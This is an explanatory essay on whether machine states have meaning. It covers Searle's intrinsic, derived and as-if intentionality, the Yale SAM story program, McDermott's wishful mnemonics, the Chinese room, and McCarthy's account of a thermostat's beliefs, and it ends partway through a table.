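# Who gives machine states their meaning? Observer-relative meaning and "as-if" attributions of understanding to AI

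## Literal, derived and as-if meaning

When the heating comes on in a room that is already warm, someone may remark that the thermostat thinks it is cold. The speaker could mean three things. They might mean literally that the device has a thought about the temperature, of the same sort as a shivering person's. They might make the weaker claim that some state of the device, such as a closed switch, stands for "too cold" because engineers built it to do so and people read it that way. Or they might be speaking figuratively, and mean only that the device behaves like a person who thinks the room is cold.

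People say that many machines understand things, and they say it constantly about chatbots. Philosophers of mind have long disputed whether such statements are ever literally true. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) did much to shape the current debate, beginning with *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle held that running a program never gives a machine any understanding, and that whatever meaning we find in its symbols comes from the people who program, use and interpret it. His opponents have answered in several ways, some of them incompatible with one another.

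Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. The term has "no special connection with intending", as Searle (1995) points out in *The Construction of Social Reality*, though English speakers tend to hear one. Intending to go to the movies is one intentional state among many, along with beliefs, hopes and perceptions. The object of an intentional state need not exist, as with a thought about Harry Potter, and some conscious states have no object, such as anxiety about nothing in particular.

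The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* credits the nineteenth-century psychologist Franz Brentano with reviving the term "intentionality" from medieval philosophy. Brentano called intentionality the mark of the mental. This raises a puzzle about printed words, which are also about things even though nobody thinks a page has a mind.

### Three sentences about thirst

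Searle addresses the puzzle in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) by comparing three sentences. A man who has had nothing to drink all day says "I am thirsty". He says that his lawn, which nobody has watered for a week, is thirsty. He also says that in French "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

When the man says he is thirsty, a conscious feeling makes the sentence true. The feeling involves a desire to drink, so it is about something. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality (other authors say "original"), meaning that the state is about something whether or not anyone interprets it. The lawn has no such state. It lacks water, and the speaker calls it thirsty by analogy with a person who lacks water. Searle calls such descriptions "as-if" and insists that as-if intentionality is no intentionality at all, rather than a weak form of it.

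The French sentence, by contrast, really does mean what the man says it means. But the same letters could have meant something else, or nothing, and they have their meaning because French speakers use them to express their own mental states. Searle calls this derived intentionality. Maps of California have it too, and Searle thinks pictures of Winston Churchill do as well.

Derived and as-if meaning are easy to confuse in machines because one device can show both. The figure 17 on a thermostat's display really means seventeen degrees, just as a word really means something. But for Searle, the thermostat "perceives" a drop in temperature only in the as-if sense, like a carburettor that "knows" when to enrich the fuel mixture. Recent writing on chatbots can obscure this difference. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which bases its definitions broadly on Searle's, describes derived intentionality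 as aboutness that outside agents or practices attribute to a system. Attribution alone doesn't distinguish derived from as-if meaning, since people also attribute thirst to lawns. The French sentence differs from the lawn because it really has the meaning people attribute to it.

Searle does not object to as-if talk in itself. In 1980 he said that we naturally extend our own intentionality to our tools because they are extensions of our purposes. In 1992 he called such attributions harmless ("The only mistake is to take them literally") and expected some of the metaphors to acquire new literal meanings. He makes too little of this last concession. If "knows" acquires a literal sense that fits carburettors, then "the carburettor knows" will be true in that sense, and the only remaining question will be whether people know things in the same sense, which Searle has to deny.

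Searle argues that anyone who denies the distinction between literal and as-if meaning will have to say that everything in nature has a mind, because everything behaves with some regularity. Even a dropped stone would want to reach the centre of the earth and follow a rule for getting there. He quotes two pharmacologists, Sarna and Otterson, who in 1988 called the gut a "highly intelligent organ" with a developed ability to make decisions, and asks whether anyone really sees no difference in principle between this "gut brain" and the brain.

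This argument works well against anyone who thinks a mental description is true as soon as it fits. It is much weaker against someone who asks for more, for example that the description help us predict things we could not easily predict without it. Saying that a falling body "wants" to fall adds nothing to what we can predict from the law of falling bodies. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, Searle's most persistent critic on this point, writes in his *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993) that he had composed and rebutted a version of the same argument a dozen years earlier.

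Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, complains that Searle uses "intrinsic" in three senses: settled by lower-level properties, definable in a particular vocabulary such as that of physics, and simply real, as opposed to as-if or derived. In the thirst sentences Searle means "real". He adds that he is not contrasting "intrinsic" with "relational", as we do when we say that the moon intrinsically has mass but is a satellite only in relation to the earth. So the distinction alone doesn't settle whether a state could have real aboutness because of its relations with things outside it, though Searle thinks, on separate grounds, that it could not.

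### Facts that depend on people

Derived meaning is one of the features Searle calls observer-relative. Mass and molecules would exist even if there had never been any people, but an object is a chair or a bathtub only because of how people use or regard it, so a naturally formed object of the same shape would not be one in a world without people. Searle's rough test, in *Social Ontology* (2006), is whether the fact could have existed in a world without conscious agents. Being a twenty-dollar bill fails this test, because a sheet with the same physics and chemistry might in principle exist in such a world but would not be money there.

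The test is only rough because attitudes also need conscious agents, yet Searle does not regard them as observer-relative. A shopper can think "this is a twenty-dollar bill" regardless of how anyone else interprets the shopper's thoughts. So Searle thinks money and word meanings depend on mental states, which do not themselves depend on interpretation. Dennett denies that mental states are independent of interpretation in this way.

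A feature can be observer-relative without being a matter of opinion, as the claim that Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens is. The paper in Searle's hand is a twenty-dollar bill only because people collectively accept such paper as money, but a person who denies that it is one is wrong. People also can't assign observer-relative features at will. Only some objects are suited to use as chairs, for example.

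The same goes for words. A tourist who believes that "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very hungry" is wrong about a fact, even though French speakers brought that fact about. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that English might never have existed if the Angles and Saxons had died out before reaching Britain, and that its words have their standing meanings by convention, not because of their shapes or sounds. So showing that the meaning of a machine's output comes from people does not show that the output means nothing, or that it means whatever a reader likes. The paper does conclude that the outputs mean nothing, but it relies on a further premise about speakers' intentions.

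Searle extends observer-relativity to biology. It is a physical fact that the heart pumps blood, but he says that pumping is its *function* only because we value life and survival. On his view, if we thought the most important thing in the universe was to glorify God with thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump. Dennett finds this absurd, because it implies that aeroplane wings are really for flying but eagles' wings are not. The dispute matters because some philosophers want natural functions to determine what an animal's or a machine's states mean. If someone has to assign every function, their account still depends on an interpreter.

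### Programs, states and language models

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by their form; semantics is what the symbols mean. Formal logic separates the two. A logician specifies some symbols and rules for turning strings of them into other strings, and only afterwards, if at all, says what the symbols stand for. A clerk could apply the rule "from 'P and Q', write 'P'" without knowing what 'P' stood for.

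A program is a set of instructions of this formal kind. In the scheme that the mathematician Alan Turing devised, each instruction pairs a condition with an action on a tape of symbols, such as rewriting a 0 as a 1 or moving one square to the left. Machine states are a computer's physical conditions from moment to moment, such as the voltages in its circuits. These voltages are not themselves 0s and 1s, but engineers let one voltage, such as four volts, count as 0 and another, such as seven, count as 1. When a physical system really runs a program, philosophers say that it implements the program. Searle came to think that even implementing a program depends on people. He wrote to The New York Review of Books in 1990 that a thing is a symbol only if some agent uses it, or could use it, as one.

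A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetical units, that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Ordinary software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network's behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers called weights, which training adjusts, first to improve the predictions. An activation is a number that a unit produces while the network processes a particular input. Activations change with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training. A chatbot is a language model with further training for conversation.

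When people say that a chatbot means or understands something, they may therefore be talking about the sentences it prints, the activations behind them, or the whole system, and an argument about one of these may not apply to the others. Derived meaning seems easiest to attribute to printed sentences, especially those from older text generators, such as systems that turn the results of a weather simulation into a written forecast. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) notes that engineers designed such systems so that the words would faithfully represent the data. But when ChatGPT prints "those pieces", apparently referring to some author's works, no designer has decided that the phrase should refer to those works.

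### What could make the attribution true

Searle himself holds that mental descriptions of computers are false except as figures of speech. In his view, a computer's outputs may have derived meaning, but the machine understands no more than a car or an adding machine does. He allows that human understanding comes in degrees (his German was worse than his French) but writes that the computer's understanding "is zero".

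Others defend the descriptions as useful. The mild version of this defense hardly conflicts with Searle. A programmer who says "it thinks the file is still open" may find the bug faster that way, without having to believe anything about minds. Dennett's version does conflict with Searle. Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He holds that where this works, whether for machines, animals or people, there is no further fact about whether the system has those beliefs and desires. On his view all intentionality is derived, so machines do not lack an intrinsic kind that people have. He and Searle disagree less about thermostats than about whether a person's thirst is a fact beyond the success of describing the person as thirsty.

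Some researchers have said that words like "understand" are literally true of computers. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as human cognition, and Searle said he liked how straightforward this was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon and Eisenstadt returned to the claim in 2002, citing three actual programs as evidence. They argued that these programs learn what words apply to by associating them with things detected through sensory input, and that understanding is easier to establish in a machine than in a person because anyone can inspect a program's workings. They also said that nobody can settle the matter without a definition of "understand" that supplies a test. A sceptic can accept everything they report about the programs and still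 reject the definition. Searle offers no rival definition and thinks clear cases are enough, such as his own understanding of English and his total lack of it in Chinese.

A machine's states might also have real meaning that is fixed by something other than an interpreter. Defenders of this idea usually say that causal connections fix the meaning. On one approach, a state gets its meaning from its connections with other states of the same system, so a computer's state represents kiwis because of its links to the states for "bird" and "flightless". On another, the state must be connected to actual kiwis. This second approach is appealing because a photograph of Turing is still a photograph of Turing even if everyone who sees it takes it for somebody else, which suggests that its content is separate from people's interpretation of it. Searle, however, would trace a picture's content back to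 human agents, as his Churchill example shows.

Fred Dretske, another philosopher in this group, also required a state to have the right history before it could have meaning of its own. He compared the states of most machines to counterfeit money, which may be indistinguishable from real money but lacks the right history. He agreed with Searle that when people use an adding machine, the people do the adding. But he thought that learning could supply the right history, so his account appears to allow that the states of machines that learn could have their own meaning.

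These distinctions concern meaning and understanding, and consciousness is relevant only where an author makes meaning depend on it, as Searle does. He holds that a state can be about something while its owner is not conscious of it, as when someone who believes that Bill Clinton is president is thinking about other things, but only if the state could in principle become conscious. Dennett objects that this principle has an awkward consequence. If biologists found a state of a spider's nervous system that seemed to represent where the fly was in the web, they could not say whether it really did until they knew whether spiders are conscious, and Searle admits he has no idea whether fleas or snails are. Readers who don't share the principle can treat understanding and consciousness as separate questions. A program might then understand a language without being conscious, and a robot might be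 about as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

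## A story program said to understand restaurants

In the mid-1970s a group at Yale University wrote SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), a program that answered questions about very simple stories. It was based on a theory by the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson. When Searle attacked the idea that computers understand, he used Schank's programs as his example because he knew them best, and he added that his argument did not depend on their details. That may be true, but the details matter for the more modest question of how much of the understanding people found in SAM was in the program and how much was in the names its programmers had given to its parts.

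### How SAM dealt with a burnt hamburger

People leave out most of what happens when they tell a story. If we hear that John went to a restaurant and ordered lasagna, we assume he sat down first. Schank and Abelson proposed that people fill such gaps from stored knowledge of routine situations, which they called scripts. Bower (1979) gives visiting a dentist and asking for directions as examples, and explains that each person acquires hundreds of scripts through direct or vicarious experience. SAM's programmers wrote its three regular scripts, which covered taking a bus, taking the subway and eating in a restaurant.

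In outline, the restaurant script was a list of events. *Understanding Connected Text*, a set of lecture slides on the Yale programs, lists seven: going to the restaurant, being seated, reading the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. Each event had slots for a customer, a waiter, some food and so on. The slides also reproduce SAM's answers about a story in which John goes to a restaurant and orders a hot dog. The waiter says there aren't any, so John asks for a hamburger. The hamburger arrives burnt, and John leaves.

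Before SAM could compare a sentence with the script, the system's parser put the sentence into a standard form that ignored differences of wording. It replaced verbs with a small set of basic acts. One of these, PTRANS, stood for moving something from one place to another. "Walked into Leone's" and "came into Leone's from the subway" therefore both matched the same pattern, in which a person PTRANSes himself to the inside of a restaurant.

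The program then searched for a script with a matching pattern. Each slot accepted only fillers of the right class. The program classified a hamburger as a food and a waiter as a human, so it could distinguish a waiter bringing a hamburger from a waiter bringing the check. John's arrival matched the start of the restaurant script, so the program put John in the customer slot and began comparing new sentences with the events the script made likely next. After an order, these included cooking, serving, eating and paying, but not leaving, because in the script a customer who orders is then obliged to pay.

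Where the story skipped something, the program copied the missing events from the script. The story omits John sitting down, so SAM added the default sequence, in which the customer looks around, sees an empty table, walks over to it and sits. The programmers had also written detours for common problems, such as waiting when no table is free or washing dishes when the customer can't pay. The burnt hamburger must have matched a detour that ends the visit early, in which the customer gets angry and walks out.

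This produced a chain of events, each making the next possible, and SAM took its answers from the chain. When someone asked whether John sat down, it printed "Probably", presumably because that event was there only by default. It said John didn't eat the hamburger because it was overdone. When asked whether he paid, it answered no: "John was angry because the hamburger was overdone so he left the restaurant." The story doesn't mention anger or say whether John ate or paid, and it describes the hamburger as "burnt", not "overdone". The word probably changed because SAM's programmers represented cooking as a change on a numerical scale called COOKSTATE.

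Wendy Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* (1975) describes the rules that produced such answers, and they are simpler than the answers suggest. To answer "why" questions about normal events, the program used a small hierarchy of goals, with eating at the top and being seated, ordering, paying and leaving below it. It found the event in the hierarchy and gave the next goal on the level above as the reason, or the next goal on the same level if there was none above. By these rules, John went to the restaurant so that he could eat, but he paid so that he could leave. The rules could not answer why John ate, because eating was the top goal.

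Another rule determined what SAM added to a "no". In one story a hostess brings John the menu, and SAM's answer to "Did the waiter give John a menu?" was "No, the hostess gave John a menu." The script specifies that the customer gets a menu but not who brings it, so the program treated the variable part of the question as its point. This clever rule makes the answer sound as if the program had noticed what the questioner wanted to know.

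Lehnert acknowledged that the rules couldn't handle every question. Suppose the waiter drops John's hamburger on the floor on the way from the kitchen, and John eats it anyway. If we ask a person why, they will say that he can't have known. To reach that answer, a program would have to work out what John had seen, and Lehnert considered such problems "far from resolved". SAM could explain what John did about the burnt hamburger because a programmer had anticipated that situation.

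Matching could also go wrong at the start. FRUMP, a related program that summarized news stories, processed the headline "Pope's death shakes the western hemisphere" and reported an earthquake.

### What people claimed for such programs

FRUMP stood for Fast Reading Understanding and Memory Program, and the Yale group subtitled its 1975 report on SAM "A Story Understander". The group's considered statements were more careful. In *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding*, Schank and Abelson (1977) wrote that people and machines share the problem of making sense of what they hear, "each in their own way". They added in *Plans* that it would be nice if all stories consisted of scripts, because then SAM "would be capable of understanding any story for which it had the knowledge".

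Searle set out to refute two stronger claims, that the machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories. He attributed both to the "partisans of strong AI" without quoting either from Schank. Schank and Abelson's book was also a theory of human knowledge, and it used "understanding" for both people and SAM, so it is easy to see why Searle read it this way. The word could also be read as a technical term for what SAM did.

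In 1963, Newell and Simon claimed much more plainly that computers have the same kind of cognition as people. In 1976 they stated a general principle that would support this claim, the *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis*. A physical symbol system is a physical device that stores symbols and builds new arrangements of them according to rules, as SAM did. According to the hypothesis, anything that shows general intelligence is such a system, and any such system that is large enough can be organized to show it. If this is true, SAM fell short of a human reader only in size and organization.

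The hypothesis is about exhibiting intelligence, though, and a system might exhibit plenty of it without understanding its own symbols. Getting from the hypothesis to the 1963 claim requires a further assumption, which Searle rejects, that whatever behaves intelligently by handling symbols also understands what they mean.

### Changing the names

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott criticized his fellow AI researchers for using what he called wishful mnemonics. A mnemonic is a name that a programmer gives a routine or a piece of data as a reminder of its purpose. The computer doesn't use the name's meaning, so any other string of characters would work. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's sums up the mistake as naming things after what you would like the program to do. In a passage that Melanie Mitchell quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021),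 McDermott says that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and is likely to mislead himself most of all. McDermott says the researcher should instead name it G0034 and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

One of McDermott's own targets was the General Problem Solver, an early program by Newell and Simon. He proposed renaming it the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". He acknowledged that most people in AI were responsible workers in a difficult field, but said that praising anyone was "beyond the scope of this paper".

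*Truly Part of You*, an essay on what it takes to really know something, repeats another of McDermott's examples. A programmer who wants a machine to know that happiness is a state of mind links the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott advised replacing such names with arbitrary codes and seeing whether the programmer still admires the result. If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the program contains only the information that happiness is a G1073, and if HAPPINESS also becomes a code, the programmer has nothing left to admire.

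SAM does better than this. In a simplified notation, the part of the restaurant script that deals with the burnt hamburger would look something like this:

```
ORDER(CUSTOMER, FOOD) -> SERVE(WAITER, FOOD) -> EAT(CUSTOMER, FOOD)
    -> PAY(CUSTOMER) -> LEAVE(CUSTOMER)
after SERVE, if BURNT(FOOD):  ANGRY(CUSTOMER) -> LEAVE(CUSTOMER)
```

With arbitrary codes in place of the names, it becomes:

```
G1(G11, G12) -> G2(G13, G12) -> G3(G11, G12)
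    -> G4(G11) -> G5(G11)
after G2, if G6(G12):  G7(G11) -> G5(G11)
```

If we leave the program's dictionary unchanged, so that "hamburger" can still fill G12 and G7 still comes out as "angry", SAM will print exactly the same answers as before. When we ask whether John paid, it will search the chain for G4, fail to find it, find that G6 and G7 led to G5 instead, and print the sentence about the overdone hamburger. The order of events, the defaults and the detour that skips payment are all really in the program, so FILL-GAPS-FROM-SCRIPT would be an accurate name for it.

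Suppose we replace the words in the dictionary too, so that the program takes in codes and prints codes. It will still pair the same questions with the same answers, but nobody could tell from the printout that it had anything to do with food. The coded lines fit a visit to the barber just as well. The customer asks for a haircut, the barber gives him one, and he looks at it in the mirror, pays and leaves. If the haircut is crooked, he gets angry and leaves without paying. As *Truly Part of You* puts it, "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back." A fuller script, with menus and chefs, would rule out the barber and help a person work out what the codes had stood for. Searle and his critics disagree about whether it would also give the codes a meaning of their own.

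The word "angry" shows how much a reader adds. In one of Lehnert's stories, John reads the menu, becomes very angry and leaves. Her rules explain his leaving by his anger but don't explain the anger, whereas a person would wonder whether the prices caused it. People know what makes customers angry and what angry customers are likely to do next, and they read this into the one word on the printout. In the script fragment above, G7 is just something that comes between G6 and G5.

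The essay also suggests asking whether a system could regenerate a piece of knowledge if somebody deleted it. A person who forgot how restaurants work could relearn it by going to a few. SAM would have needed a programmer to type the script back in. This difference is real, but it concerns where the script came from. A program that worked out its own scripts from thousands of stories could pass this test, and one could still ask whether it understood them.

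Mitchell applies McDermott's complaint to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. Researchers name a test after the skill they hope it measures, and a high score then leads to headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint about the name of the whole field, which she calls a marketing term from its first use, in a grant proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy and others. Some people recommend more cautious wording. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, suggests saying that a system's output contains the answer, not that the system knows it. This is sensible where nobody has shown that the system knows anything. But McDermott's test only rules out a bad reason for using a word like "know" or "understand", and there might be good ones.

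Users can attribute more understanding to a program than the evidence supports, even if they never see the programmer's labels. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations and, in its best-known version, imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence for a keyword and rearranged the rest by a stored rule, so that "I am unhappy" might come back as "How long have you been unhappy?" Weizenbaum called its sets of rules "scripts" years before Schank used the term, but they had almost nothing in common with Schank's, and ELIZA had nothing like SAM's chain of events. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after exchanging a few lines with it. This doesn't prove that she thought it understood her, since people also like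 to be alone when they write a diary. But Weizenbaum was alarmed at how readily people confided in ELIZA, and this kind of over-attribution is now often called the "ELIZA effect".

### A man who never hears the labels

Searle's Chinese room thought experiment of 1980 takes the renaming to its limit by putting a person in the computer's place. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for relating it to the first, then a third with further rules for which Chinese symbols to hand back. He tells the symbols apart only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story", the third "questions", the symbols he hands back "answers to the questions", and the English rules "the program". These are the parts of a program like SAM, and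 Searle's sample story is also about a man who walks out over a burnt hamburger.

Searle then supposes that, with practice and better rules, his Chinese answers become as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, the two sets of answers look equally good. But he understands the English stories and has no idea that the Chinese ones are about restaurants. He has everything a program could give a machine, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that no machine understands anything merely because it runs a program.

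The labels on the batches therefore make no difference to what happens in the room. If the people outside started calling the first batch "the laundry list", the man would follow the same rules and hand back the same symbols. So their calling it a restaurant script is no evidence that anyone or anything in the room takes it to be about restaurants. McDermott had made much the same point about the label UNDERSTAND.

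But the outsiders' labels are also true. The second batch is a story about a hamburger, because that is what those sentences mean in Chinese. The symbols have this derived meaning even if the man doesn't know it, just as a letter in French keeps its meaning when a postman who knows no French carries it. Searle writes that the symbols in a computer "don't symbolize anything", but his example supports at most the claim that they symbolize nothing *to the man*. The label "story" is correct because of how Chinese speakers use the sentences. Their conventions can't make the label UNDERSTAND correct, because it describes what the machine does with the sentences.

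Searle and McDermott also disagree about whether a program could ever deserve such a label. McDermott thinks the programmer has to prove that it does, and might succeed. Searle thinks no program could deserve it, however good its rules. To show that, he needs more than the observation that the labels don't affect what the program does.

Searle's remark that our tools are extensions of our purposes explains why the labels come so naturally. SAM's programmers wanted a machine that would do what people do with stories, and they named its parts accordingly. In the same way, people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Searle thinks that if the programmers meant only that SAM understands in the way the door does, the matter isn't worth discussing. This undersells SAM, which could combine a stored routine with a new story and print things the story had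 left out, while the door has only one response to one signal. Even if both descriptions are figurative, we could learn much more from the one about SAM.

### Jekyll, Hyde and the whole system

Searle describes an objection from people at Berkeley, which he calls the systems reply. According to this reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored batches of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by imagining that the man memorizes the rules and the symbols, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. Everything in the system is now in the man. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle argues that the system can't either, "because the system is just a part of him".

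That last step is a mistake, because something can be false of a whole but true of one of its parts. For example, a ship can't fly, even if it carries a helicopter that can.

John McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, makes a similar point using Robert Louis Stevenson's story about Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde, who share a body. He calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process that the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy contends that Jekyll does, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met". In Stevenson's story, the two seem to take turns with the body, but McCarthy notes that in Searle's example, Hyde works through a program that specifies Jekyll. Programmers are used to this arrangement. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and it can run a chess program without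 having any instructions about chess of its own.

McCarthy doesn't list the other conditions in his comment, so he has shown only that Hyde's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether Jekyll understands it. That is enough to block Searle's quick argument that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't. McCarthy doesn't show that Jekyll understands Chinese, or say that SAM met the conditions.

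Searle foresaw a version of this reply, in which the man contains one subsystem that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He answers that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one "knows only that 'squiggle squiggle' is followed by 'squoggle squoggle'". The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding, he says, is that it gives the right outputs, and the dispute is about whether right outputs are enough. By this standard, he adds, stomachs would understand too, since at some level of description they also process information. A stomach's input is food, but that doesn't distinguish it from the Chinese subsystem, because the Chinese isn't information to the man either.

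Searle is right that his opponents can't just assume that the system understands. But he makes an assumption of his own about what the Chinese subsystem knows. The symbols are just "squiggle squiggle" to the man, and when Searle says that the subsystem knows nothing more about them, he assumes that following rules about symbols can never amount to knowing what they mean, which is what the example was supposed to prove. The stomach is also a weaker comparison than he suggests, because nobody can ask a stomach about a restaurant and get a sensible answer without first inventing a code that supplies the answer.

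Searle also discusses a suggestion from Yale that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot that could see, walk and eat, since a camera pointed at hamburgers might supply the connection between symbol and hamburger that SAM lacked. Searle puts the man inside the robot. Some of his Chinese symbols now come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before. Searle also points out that the suggestion gives up the original claim, since it makes understanding depend on causal connections with the world as well as on the program. He is right about that, and it matters for Newell and Simon's claim. But his example again shows only that the man learns nothing from the camera, not that a symbol regularly caused by hamburgers isn't about hamburgers.

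SAM was nothing like the fluent speaker in Searle's example. It took about eight minutes to process a nine-sentence story, even with a whole PDP-10 computer to itself, and it couldn't handle a story in which the cook makes the lasagna while the wine steward pours the wine. A person can accept the systems reply and still doubt that SAM as a whole understood much.

The remaining claim is that such programs explain how people understand stories. Searle called it incredible but admitted that he hadn't shown it to be false. McCarthy, who disagreed with Searle about Jekyll, also rejected the claim, writing that a program that understands is no more a theory of understanding than a man who understands is. He thought a useful theory would have to contain much more than the assertion that "the following program understands about restaurants". He couldn't decide whether this complaint applied to Searle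 or just to some of the researchers Searle was criticizing.

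## A thermostat said to have beliefs

When McCarthy wrote that Dr. Jekyll would understand Chinese given certain other conditions, he had already tried to state such conditions for simpler mental terms. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) is mainly about belief. McCarthy says little there about understanding, which he found hard to define even for people. His simplest example of a machine with beliefs is a thermostat, which he chose "partly as a provocation" to people who thought such talk was sloppy. Searle responded by attacking the example in print and then on the radio.

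### When a mental word is in order

According to McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* when the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is *useful* when it helps us understand the machine's structure, its past or future behavior, or how to repair or improve it. McCarthy thinks ascribing beliefs to thermostats is legitimate but not very useful, because people can understand a thermostat perfectly well without the word "believes". The word is easiest to apply to simple machines whose workings we know, but it helps most when we don't know how a machine works.

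He also ascribes mental qualities one at a time, so a machine might have beliefs but no beliefs about its own beliefs, and nothing like love or hate. He refuses to discuss the objection that a machine must do something more before any mental word can apply to it.

If we have the complete listing of a program, we can find out what it will do by simulating it together with its surroundings, without using the word "belief". McCarthy accepts this but still gives six reasons for using the word. Most of them apply to another of his examples, a time-sharing system, which is a program that divides one computer among many users. Suppose a user complains that the system won't run his job. Perhaps the system believes that he doesn't want to run it, has just run it, or has used up his quota.

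The listing contains the system's instructions but not its current state, which people usually can't observe directly. "It believes he has just run" may be the easiest way to express what a technician has learned about that state. A full simulation might be a billion times too slow, or require facts about the users that nobody has, while the technician can work out what follows from a belief without a computer. Reasoning from beliefs can also lead to general conclusions that no finite number of simulations would establish. Beliefs and goals are often easier to follow than a listing, and they are probably close to what the designer had in mind. So the technician can diagnose a fault as a false belief, then read just enough of the program to see how the machine represents that belief and what caused it. The best way to explain how two programs differ may also be to say what one believes and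 the other doesn't.

McCarthy calls these reasons epistemological because they come from limits on what people can find out and calculate. Programmers also ignore a computer's transistors, but they lose nothing because the program's instructions determine the result. When we describe people by their beliefs, the description is always incomplete, so we can't fully predict what they will do even if the underlying machinery is deterministic.

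### Two kinds of definition

McCarthy blamed much of the trouble with defining mental terms on the kinds of definition philosophers had used, and he proposed two others. One is definition relative to an approximate theory, in which a term can have a definite meaning within the theory but no definite meaning outside it.

Take a detailed theory T, which describes the world by states s, and a rough theory T′, which uses states s′. McCarthy writes atp(s, T′) for "the rough theory applies when the world is in state s", and corr(s, s′) for "s′ corresponds to s". He then requires two things:

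```
∀s. ( atp(s, T′)  ⊃  ∃s′. corr(s, s′) )
∀s s′. ( corr(s, s′)  ⊃  f(s) = f′(s′) )
```

Whenever the rough theory applies, some rough state corresponds to the detailed one, and the two theories agree about the quantities they share. For a thermostat, the detailed theory T could be the physics of the metal strip inside, which bends as the temperature changes. The detailed state s would then include the strip's exact position, and the rough state s′ might be just "believes the room is too cold". The shared quantity f would be the signal to the furnace, which must be the same whether we calculate it from the strip or from the belief. If someone removes the strip, the rough theory no longer applies.

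The rough theory can also contain quantities that match nothing in the detailed one. McCarthy's examples are statements about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a theory says that u = f(x, y, z), with f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5, and that x, y and z are all 1. Within the theory, "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true, because x can change while y and z stay the same. In the real world, whatever made x equal 2 might have changed y as well. Yet people often settle such questions. For example, two ski instructors disagree about whether a student would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, then watch a film of the fall and agree that he would have. McCarthy thinks they can agree because they share a theory of skiing, even though neither has worked out how the rest of the world would have differed.

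The sentence "If the thermostat had believed the room was too hot, it would have turned off the heat" works the same way. In the rough theory we just swap one belief for another, while in the physics the strip could have ended up in a different position in countless ways, some of which, such as a fire in the room, would have changed much else.

McCarthy's other kind of definition starts from a predicate B(s, p), which is true when a machine in state s believes the sentence p. If we know how a particular machine works, we can write such a predicate for it by hand. We would like a general formula, B(W, M, s, p), that gives the beliefs of any machine M in any world W, but McCarthy thinks this is impossible. He proposes instead a predicate β(W, M, B), which is true when B is a *good* account of what M believes in W. He calls this a second-order definition because β applies to another predicate.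 An account is good if the beliefs it ascribes agree with our ideas of what the machine would believe, even if those beliefs are false.

He then lists the criteria for a good account of a machine's beliefs. The beliefs should include some of their own obvious consequences, be as consistent as possible, and change at a reasonable pace through inference, observation or messages from outside. As much of the machine's behavior as possible should consist of actions it believes will achieve its goals. If the machine makes assertions, it should believe them, unless we think it has a reason to lie. We will sometimes want to include beliefs about its own state of mind. We should also prefer a smaller set of beliefs to a larger one if it accounts for the behavior equally well, so we should ascribe no beliefs to a stone that just lies there.

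None of this requires the machine to contain sentences. We choose the language for our own convenience, so we can state a dog's beliefs in English. If several accounts pass the test, the machine has only the beliefs common to all the reasonably good ones. McCarthy doesn't expect several to pass often. He compares finding an account to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless the message is very short.

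### Three beliefs and a goal

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the temperature is a degree below the setting and off when it is a degree above. In between, it leaves the heat as it is. With a setting of 20 degrees, his simplest account of its beliefs looks like this:

| Temperature | Belief | Message to the furnace |
|---|---|---|
| 19 degrees or lower | The room is too cold | Too cold |
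| Between 19 and 21 | The room is OK | None |
| 21 degrees or higher | The room is too hot | Too hot |

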